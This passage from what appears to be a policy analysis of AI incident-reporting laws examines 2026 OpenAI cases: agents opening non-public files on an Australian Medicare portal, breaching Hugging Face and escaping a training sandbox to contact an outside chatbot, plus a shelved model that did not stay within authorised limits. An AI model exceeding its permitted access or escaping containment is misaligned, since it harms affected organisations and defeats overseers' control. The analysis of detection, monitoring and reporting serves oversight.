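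OpenAI also faces other inquiries. A nonprofit sued it over the breach in September, a group of 15 state attorneys general demanded information, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating several AI companies. Reuters' *California AG issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the federal investigation as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

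Hugging Face detected this breach, and the public quickly understood that it was serious. The office that administers SB 53 reports still had no reportable incident to consider, so the breach gained recognition mainly through news coverage and the attorney general. This is evidence that governments can sometimes hold a developer to account without agreed AI criteria. But a lawsuit that began four months after the attack and may take years gives developers little guidance about what they must do now.

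### A Medicare portal in Australia

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. California's complaint also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK.

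The government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself didn't know about it for at least 44 of those days, and a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that part of the delay. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 16 August, 25 days earlier than the actual notice. If it found out on 26 August or later, it told the government within 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by at most 37 days.

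Even these savings depend on the deadline applying, and SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, because nobody appears to have been hurt. If it had, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which had no part in running the portal. Australia needed a duty to notify the organisation whose files the agent had opened.

Earlier detection could have made a deadline much more useful. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion on the day it happened, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 3 July, six days before the first reconstructed actions in the Hugging Face attack. Officials could then have asked whether other agents had escaped. They might still have done nothing, especially if one agent opening a few files looked like an isolated mistake.

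A deadline that started on the day of the incident would give companies a stronger reason to look for breaches. But it would also punish a careful developer that took a month to uncover a well-hidden breach. A regulator could instead require continuous monitoring and set a separate deadline for reporting any breaches found.

OpenAI's monitoring seems to have been faster by September. On 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours until people intervened. Detecting a problem quickly doesn't ensure a quick response. The incidents were different, so comparing them doesn't show how much the monitoring improved.

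In the Medicare case, detection came too late and notification took even longer. The lawsuit could bring consequences if the state can prove its claims.

### Astra's restrictions and the shelved release

OpenAI's framework has a level above "high" called "critical". For cybersecurity, this level covers models that may be able to carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. It paused any internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers with those functions restricted.

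The published threshold probably influenced this decision. OpenAI had set its risk levels before the summer's incidents, and it restricted the type of ability that had put Astra at the critical level. If the incidents had been the only reason, one might have expected a more general delay.

The timing suggests that the Hugging Face breach also influenced OpenAI, which tightened its controls less than three weeks after disclosing its part in it. In February, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk for cybersecurity as a precaution, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy, where it accepted indirect tests as sufficient. In August, it tightened controls because it couldn't rule out the more dangerous level. This difference is consistent with the breach having made OpenAI apply its criteria more cautiously, but doesn't prove it, because stricter treatment would be sensible for a more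 capable model even without a breach.

The decision to shelve Astra's successor looks less like the result of a published threshold. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The critical level for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do, whereas these tests concerned what it tends to do. The incident of 20 September had also just shown what could happen when an agent ignored its limits, and OpenAI was already under investigation by the state.

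OpenAI restricted one release because of a published threshold, and withheld GPT-6.1 entirely because of concern about behaviour that had no comparable public limit. The threshold was still useful, because it gave OpenAI's staff a reason to restrict particular functions and gave outsiders a way to ask whether the company had done so. But the GPT-6.1 decision suggests that a company can act on a worrying test result without first publishing a pass mark.

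Detection and recognition both worked in these two decisions. OpenAI found something in its tests that worried it, and people inside the company had the authority to act and used it. The immediate consequence fell on OpenAI, which restricted or delayed its own product. A regulator can't count on the next developer to do the same, particularly if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

If OpenAI registered its release conditions before each test, as heart researchers register their main outcomes, an outside reviewer could better separate the effects of the criteria from the effects of events.

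### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

All four cases involve OpenAI, and three arose within a few months of one another. OpenAI has disclosed more of its failures than many competitors. When the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had reported models escaping their tests, according to KQED. Other developers may have had fewer escapes, noticed fewer, or not reported them. Ranking companies by known incidents could therefore put the most open ones last.

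According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents when the state sued, but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. The public therefore knew about at most a third of the incidents OpenAI had admitted, and nobody knows how many others the company's own review had missed.

Prominent cases also leave out most successes, such as a developer that reads SB 53 and quietly spends two more months on safeguards.

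Even if the four cases were a random sample and one counted as a success, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 0.6% to 81%, which is consistent with almost any opinion about the laws.

A regulator could estimate the number of missed incidents by comparing two independent searches. In a hypothetical example, a developer's review finds 80 incidents and an outside team finds 40, including 20 that the developer also found. The developer found half of the outside team's incidents, so if it also found half of all incidents, the total is about 160. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the well-hidden ones. Embedded evaluators could do the second search if they had full access to the records and the developer didn't tell them where to look.

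### Changes that California is considering

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that could make such outside checks more common. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Gujarat trial suggests that these standards will help most if they also cover who appoints and pays the auditor.

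On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations for going further, developed with advice from a group that included Gillian Hadfield. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to report more incidents and maintain verified ways to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown.

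State standards would have made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute easier to resolve, because OpenAI would not have written the rule it had to follow. Broader reporting could have covered both the Hugging Face breach and the Medicare incident. The power to order a shutdown would not have helped in either case until somebody noticed the agents.

The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that supports the plan, Wiblin explains that the state could do this by capping the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power much more easily than a model's intentions. But they would still have to decide which work counts as AI research, and a company could relabel some of it as other work.

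None of these recommendations is law yet. They go to the legislature, which returns on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to continue the work.

Congress could still limit what the states do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep any rules that protect people more than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would then have to decide which rules are more protective. That could be difficult if, for example, a federal law required reports on more kinds of incident but a state law required them sooner.
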